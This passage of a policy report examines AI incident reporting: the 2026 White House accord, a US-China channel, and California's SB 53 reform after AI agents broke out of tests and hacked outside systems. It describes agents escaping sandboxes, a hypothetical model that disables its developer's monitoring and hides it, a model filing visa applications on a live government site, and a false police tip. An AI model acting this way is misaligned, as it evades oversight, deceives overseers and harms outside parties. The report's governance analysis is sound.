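The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, does not commit them to any new reporting to the government. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes a one-page agreement to maintain internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the auditors answer to the companies' boards. An auditor could therefore find a serious weakness without any government official learning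 of it.

### Telling China

In late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, the White House didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents would qualify or what each side would disclose. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that before talks in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides aimed to establish.

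Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into systems in either country. He said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. In the United States, only the state laws require such reports. If an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital, the White House might learn of it from the developer, from a state office that chose to forward a report, or from the Chinese government.

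Developers may worry about where such a report would end up. Describing how an agent escaped could also reveal something about how the company builds its models, which the White House presumably wouldn't want to give a rival. A useful first message could be much shorter: the attack is an accident, this is the network traffic to block, and the company has shut the agent down.

### A flaw in everyone's software

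Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to maintain its own computers. The model finds a previously unknown flaw in a file-transfer program that hospitals, banks and water companies also use. Anyone who knows about the flaw can take over a machine running the program. The model uses the flaw to disable some of the developer's monitoring and hides what it has done.

The deception could make this a critical safety incident in California. If the model had told an engineer about the flaw instead, SB 53 wouldn't require a report. CIRCIA wouldn't cover the discovery either, because it applies only when something "actually jeopardizes" a computer system. It would then be up to the developer to warn people about a weakness in thousands of organisations' software.

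Different people need different parts of the report, and some need them much sooner:

| Who | How soon | What they need | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The program's maker** | Within hours | Full technical details | Write and test a fix |
| **CISA** | The same day | The affected versions and the severity | Warn operators and order civilian federal agencies to protect their systems |
| **NSA** | The same day | Technical details | Check whether foreign spies already use the flaw |
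| **FBI** | At once, if there has been an attack | Logs and traces of the intruder | Find victims and investigate |
| **Cal OES** | Within a day | Which essential services run the program | Warn hospitals and utilities in California |
| **CAISI** | Within a week or two | How the model found the flaw and evaded monitoring | Test whether other models can do the same |
| **Other AI developers** | Within a week or two | The weakness in the monitoring | Check their own monitors |

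The program's maker needs the report most urgently, but SB 53 doesn't list it as a recipient. The AI developer should therefore contact the maker directly, without waiting for any government.

Speed matters because someone else may find the flaw. If the chance of that were 10% each week, a figure invented for illustration, it would be about 4% after three days and 20% after 15 days, California's deadline for an ordinary report. It would be 74% after 90 days, which is how long researchers often give a company to fix a flaw before publishing it. The actual weekly chance will probably rise as more companies' models become good at finding flaws.

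Executive Order 14409 provides for a clearinghouse that could handle the technical side. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the Treasury is to set it up with the NSA and CISA to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes. If it works well, one report from a developer could reach several of the agencies in the table.

The NSA's involvement also creates a conflict of interest, because the agency both protects American computers and breaks into foreign ones. Under the policy the government published in 2017, agencies should generally tell a program's maker about a flaw, but they can keep the flaw secret if they judge it valuable enough for intelligence or law enforcement.

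Keeping software flaws secret has led to serious harm before. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before hackers stole the tool it had built to exploit the flaw and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, after the NSA apparently warned it, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May, attackers whom the United States later linked to North Korea used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

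A developer can largely prevent this by telling the program's maker first, because the flaw loses most of its value for secret attacks once a fix is on its way.

### Should states send more to Washington?

The best reason to share reports with a federal agency is that it might notice connections that the people who filed them missed. Four days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were probably responsible. When CIRCIA is in force, victims will report to CISA, while developers in California will report to Cal OES. Someone who could see both sets of reports might realise that an unidentified intruder at one company was another company's escaped agent. Investigators would then know whom to call, and the government might avoid blaming a foreign state for an American company's accident.

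Security agencies also have context that a state office lacks. Cal OES might think the file-transfer flaw was new when the NSA knew that a foreign intelligence service had been using it for months. In that case, hospitals would need to look for intruders as well as install the fix.

However, the state might never learn what an agency did with a report. An agency that combines a report with secret intelligence may classify the result, and Cal OES would then be unable to tell the developer, the Legislature or the public whether anyone had dealt with the danger. The testing framework has been kept secret, which suggests that the current administration won't favor disclosure.

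Developers may also report less if they expect their reports to be shared with other agencies. Anthropic has particular reason to be cautious. The Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk in March 2026 after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. In June, the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected it, Financial Express reported. A company in that position could fear that if it described its model's failings frankly to California's emergency services office, federal agencies would use the report against it.

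Political conflict could also hinder cooperation between state and federal officials. In September, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, accused the Trump administration of continuing to "ignore the issue of AI safety", according to WRFA. A state office might hesitate to send reports to a government its governor publicly attacks, and federal officials might be slow to help. Either response could delay help for a hospital with a vulnerable file server.

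Most of these risks come from sending the whole report, which is rarely necessary. In the file-transfer case, CISA doesn't need to know that the model deceived its developer, and CAISI could study the deception without knowing the company's name. Cal OES could send CISA the details of the flaw within a day and take longer over the rest. Officials can't weigh trade secrets against national security well in a hurry, so they should decide beforehand which kinds of information go to which agency.

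California can't force a federal agency to answer, but it could negotiate a written agreement before the first emergency. The agency would promise to use technical details only to fix the flaw and protect people from it, and to tell Cal OES within 30 days whether a fix was available. If the NSA refused those terms, Cal OES could deal with CISA alone, although CISA might still pass the details on.

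## Do mandated disclosures shape later rules?

California passed SB 53 partly to give legislators better evidence for future laws. The law has been through one round of reform so far. In November 2026, a state agency proposed much stricter rules after AI agents broke into outside systems. Governor Newsom justified the agency's work by citing incidents that were already public. Confidential filings may also have contributed, but the public incidents are enough to explain the proposals.

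### How the laws expect to be updated

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to update three definitions in SB 53: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department has to consider scientific literature, federal and international standards, and the views of academics, companies and open-source developers. It should also favour definitions that let a company work out early and easily whether the law applies to it.

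These definitions determine who has to report, but not what they report. SB 53 doesn't require the department to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face.

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend improvements to the law, but not to read the filings. Those go to Cal OES, which has no duty to suggest improvements and can choose whether to send the department any incident reports. If Cal OES noticed that every report left out the same important fact, SB 53 wouldn't require it to tell anyone who could fix the problem.

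New York gives both jobs to DIGIT. DIGIT can also write some reporting rules itself, and it can do so before it makes its first recommendations to the legislature, which are due in January 2028.

The European Union can change its Code of Practice without passing a new law. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of such codes "as appropriate", particularly as new standards emerge. The article sets no date for a review and has no provision that reviews should draw on incident reports, although the AI Office will have them. Since the Code is voluntary, companies could refuse to accept a stricter version.

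### From the break-ins to the November report

The 2026 break-ins led to proposals for reform much faster than any of these routes would have. In August, within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI called for amendments to SB 53, which regulates the company, before the state had proposed any.

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued on 18 September, cites "revelations" that AI agents had defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It also cites apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI, and calls from industry leaders for stricter regulation. It doesn't cite any developers' filings as evidence, and mentions them only as documents that someone should verify and as reports that should cover more incidents.

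Newsom gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to assess the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of changes to the law. He named four:

- placing independent evaluators inside large developers' laboratories;
- having outsiders verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the recent losses of control.

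He had therefore already chosen the main options, and the agency's job was largely to work out whether and how they could succeed. It met the deadline, 59 days after the order. Its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later.

According to the Governor of California, the agency consulted Cal OES and four outside experts: former technology executive Jason Goldman, legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, sociologist Alondra Nelson and political theorist Rob Reich. Nelson led the White House science office under President Biden, and Reich advised the US AI Safety Institute.

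### What the report proposes

Under California's proposal, the state would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency, and licensed private auditors would turn them into tests. The auditors would assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. California would see more of each audit than Illinois, which receives a redacted copy.

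Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, CalMatters reported, and the reporting duty would cover more incidents. The stricter rules might also apply to more companies, because a developer that invested heavily in AI research could count as a large frontier developer regardless of its revenue, as the auditing nonprofit AVERI noted in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favourable reactions. At present, a start-up with little revenue could spend billions training a frontier model and avoid SB 53's penalties.

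The state could order a shutdown as a backup if a developer couldn't or wouldn't contain a dangerous model. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift it when the immediate danger passed.

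Developers would have to prepare for such an order with their cloud providers. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, they would plan how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access, and independent testers would check that a model couldn't resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The agency concedes that it would be hard to shut down models already running on servers the developer doesn't control.

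After every shutdown order, Cal OES would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. This would link incidents to later rules much more clearly than SB 53 does. But if the state almost never ordered a shutdown, this duty would almost never apply. Legislators could extend it to serious incidents that didn't lead to a shutdown.

The most novel proposal concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they used to automate AI development, and the state could cap the practice if it posed a catastrophic risk.

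California had considered most of these ideas before any developer filed a report under SB 53:

| Proposal | California law now | Earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| **Mandatory outside audits** | Audits are voluntary | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024; SB 53 until September 2025 |
| **Emergency shutdown** | No express state power | SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut models down |
| **Wider incident reporting, within 48 hours** | Few near misses covered; 15 days | SB 1047, within 72 hours; the July 2025 draft of SB 53 |
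| **Whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees** | Covers employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents | SB 1047 covered contractors |
| **State safety standards** | Developers write their own frameworks | SB 1047 would have had the state issue guidance |
| **Limits on AI that designs its successors** | None | In neither bill |

None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the Legislature on standards, independent verification, "full incident reporting" and shutdown powers. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won't be in Sacramento to work on the bills. He has been elected to Congress, where he says he will introduce AI safety legislation.

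An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, almost 18 months after the attack on Hugging Face. Legislators could make a bill effective immediately with a two-thirds vote. In September, Newsom raised the possibility of a special session, CalMatters reported. AVERI was still urging him to call one after the report came out.

### What evidence moved the state

Public disclosures started this process. Newsom's order relied on them, and when he released the report, his office pointed to dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their test environments. SB 53 did little to start the process, because the state had concluded that the law didn't require a report of the best-known incident.

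Expert advice shaped the choice of remedies. Hadfield has argued since at least 2019 that governments should license private organisations to regulate AI, and the report recommends a version of this, so the recommendation can't be credited to SB 53's filings. Newsom had signed the law creating a framework for independent verifiers before he commissioned the report. KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025) reports that the state's earlier expert group recommended independent evaluation in a draft from March 2025. SB 53 took effect nine months after that draft.

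The influence of confidential filings is harder to judge. Cal OES helped develop the report, and its staff could have used what they had read without revealing it. The filings could have been especially useful on recursive self-improvement, since developers' summaries of internal use are a natural place to discuss how a company uses its models to build new ones. A proposal to cap the practice could equally have come from Cal OES's alarm at those summaries or from experts following the public debate. Legislators should ask which it was before they vote on a cap.

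The federal government also acted after public disclosures. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to use failed to load. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the White House's Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

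The day after that appointment, three federal agencies published detailed voluntary guidance on incidents during AI training and testing. The agencies had probably spent more than a few days writing it, so the visa applications may have affected its reception more than its contents. In any case, Anthropic had itself reported the episode to the government, and Hoefer doesn't credit a state filing.

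### Should disclosure come first?

Supporters of SB 53's approach argue that governments should collect evidence before they write detailed rules. A rule based on a poor understanding of AI may fail to protect anyone, and it is often difficult to remove once companies and officials have organised their work around it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote both make this argument. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the group behind the first and helped write the second, so they are not independent endorsements. The AEI report on the three state laws, published in October 2026, separately reached a similar view, even after the summer's break-ins.

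None of these reports recommends waiting indefinitely. The Carnegie report says that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". The 2025 California report accepts modelling, experiments and lessons from other industries as evidence, so it doesn't require people to be harmed before the state acts.

Critics reply that a demand for evidence can become an excuse for delay. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he said regulation should rest on "empirical evidence and science" and proposed an expert group. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, compared this to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' "deny and delay playbook". They argued that the group's report came too late in the legislative year and made a liability law harder to pass because it barely covered the issue. They didn't claim that Newsom necessarily intended this.

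Another criticism is that companies largely control what evidence exists. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the computer scientists Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a high standard of proof favours risks that are easy to study and neglects those companies have little reason to investigate. They conclude that governments should start by making companies look for risks and document them. SB 53's supporters want something similar, so the two sides disagree less about mandatory disclosure than about what should accompany it and how long the state should wait before going further.

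The events of 2026 support the critics on delay. Almost two years after the veto, Newsom asked his agencies to examine external auditors and a kill switch, both of which SB 1047 would have required. The events also support Wiener's complaint that SB 53 is too narrow. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted autonomously in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and the attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified.

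That report would have added little to OpenAI's own prompt announcement. The audits might have mattered more, because an auditor could have noticed in the spring that OpenAI was monitoring its agents poorly, although annual audits might have missed a problem with one particular test.

The critics are also right that companies influenced the evidence. Newsom responded to the incidents that developers, researchers and victims had made public. According to the Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only a minority of its loss-of-control incidents. If most of the undisclosed incidents had a different cause from the public ones, the state's proposals could address the wrong problem.

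The same events also support the argument that early rules can be wrong, and SB 53 is the best example. Legislators narrowed its definition of an incident, and within a year AI agents had attacked Hugging Face in a way the definition didn't cover. Any definition will miss something, but this one excluded evidence that would have helped legislators correct it. They could have reduced this problem by starting with a broad reporting duty and removing the categories that turned out to be useless.

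The state also gained useful information by waiting. SB 1047 put no limits on AI systems that design their successors, and legislators in 2024 didn't know that large groups of agents would break out of tests and work together. A law enacted that year would probably have needed amending too.

Lack of evidence is therefore a good reason for caution about some, but not all, of the November proposals. A cap on AI-driven research could stop useful work, and nobody knows where to set it. Wider incident reporting and outside verification are much easier to justify because they produce the evidence the state lacks. Georgetown University researchers have argued that laws like SB 53 should be a starting point rather than a limit. On that view, wider reporting and verification are sensible next steps, and most of SB 53's defenders could accept them too.

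### Making filings useful to legislators

Legislators can't compare filings if developers use the same words for different events. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warned that policymakers had no shared, practical understanding of "loss of control". RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition.

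The October federal guidance defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A *near miss* stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The visa applications look like a control incident, but they wouldn't have met SB 53's definition on the facts Anthropic disclosed, because nobody was hurt and the model doesn't seem to have deceived the company.

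California could borrow these definitions so that a developer could prepare one report for both governments. But it would need a separate category for outside attacks. The federal guidance doesn't treat it as a control incident when an agent follows an instruction that someone hid in a web page, although the damage could be just as bad.

A common form should also include at least three dates: when the incident happened, when the developer noticed it and when it told the people affected. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, apparently about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer. Cutting California's reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours would save at most 13 days after discovery and would not shorten the two months before it. A legislator who saw only the date of the report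 might shorten the deadline when slow detection had caused most of the delay.

Legislators could use incident reports to estimate how many past incidents a proposed rule might have prevented. Suppose Cal OES had 30 reports in a common format. In 18, an agent had reached the internet from a test that should have been offline. In nine, an agent had switched off its monitoring, and in three, an agent had used a stolen password. A rule requiring developers to physically disconnect such tests from the internet could have prevented at most 18 incidents. If 15 of those came from one company, an order against that company might be better than a rule for all developers.

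Companies would also need to use the same measures. The November report would have them disclose the computing power they use to automate AI development. One company might count only the power its agents used to write code, while another also counted every experiment the agents started. The second figure could be hundreds of times larger even if both companies had automated the same amount of research. A cap based on these figures would punish the company that counted more honestly, so the state should define the measure before it sets a limit.

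Legislators need some access to what the filings contain, including the internal-use risk summaries that SB 53's sharing clause leaves out. Closed briefings for a few members would help but would increase the risk of a leak.

A safer method is for legislators to send Cal OES specific questions and get totals back. They could ask how many reports a new definition would have added last year, or how many developers already meet a proposed standard. The answers would rarely identify a company, and Cal OES could provide them quickly. January would be a good time to ask, because legislators usually have until late February to introduce bills.

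California should also require Cal OES to recommend changes to the law, as New York and Illinois require their own offices to do. For each recommendation, Cal OES could state whether it relied on confidential reports, public incidents or expert advice. It wouldn't have to reveal anything about an individual filing, and legislators would know when a recommendation relied on evidence they hadn't seen.
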